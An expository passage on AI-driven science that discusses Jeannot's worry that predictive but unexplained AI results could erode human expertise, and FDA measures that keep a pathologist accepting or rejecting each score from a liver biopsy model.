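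Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, takes this argument seriously. He accepts that AI can search through more hypotheses than any human team, connect distant fields and shorten the time from an idea to a result, and that these advantages justify serious investment. But he worries, partly inspired by the Leiden Declaration, about what happens if scientists never get the explanations. They might then have theories that predict experiments very well but that no one can argue about, extend, or recognise as broken.

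Jeannot also doubts that people will remain able to explain the answers later. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will be tempted to train fewer students. Output would rise at first, but decades later fewer experts would be able to notice that a result makes no sense. Jeannot has no data on this, and universities might instead change how they train students. Still, this is a problem for any plan to use answers now and explain them later, because the plan depends on having people who can explain them.

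The FDA's steps can reduce the delay. When the evidence for a model is incomplete, a company can give the model less influence over the decision instead of waiting until somebody understands it. The liver biopsy tool went into use on these terms, with a pathologist accepting or rejecting each score. This works only as long as some pathologists can still read a biopsy without the tool.
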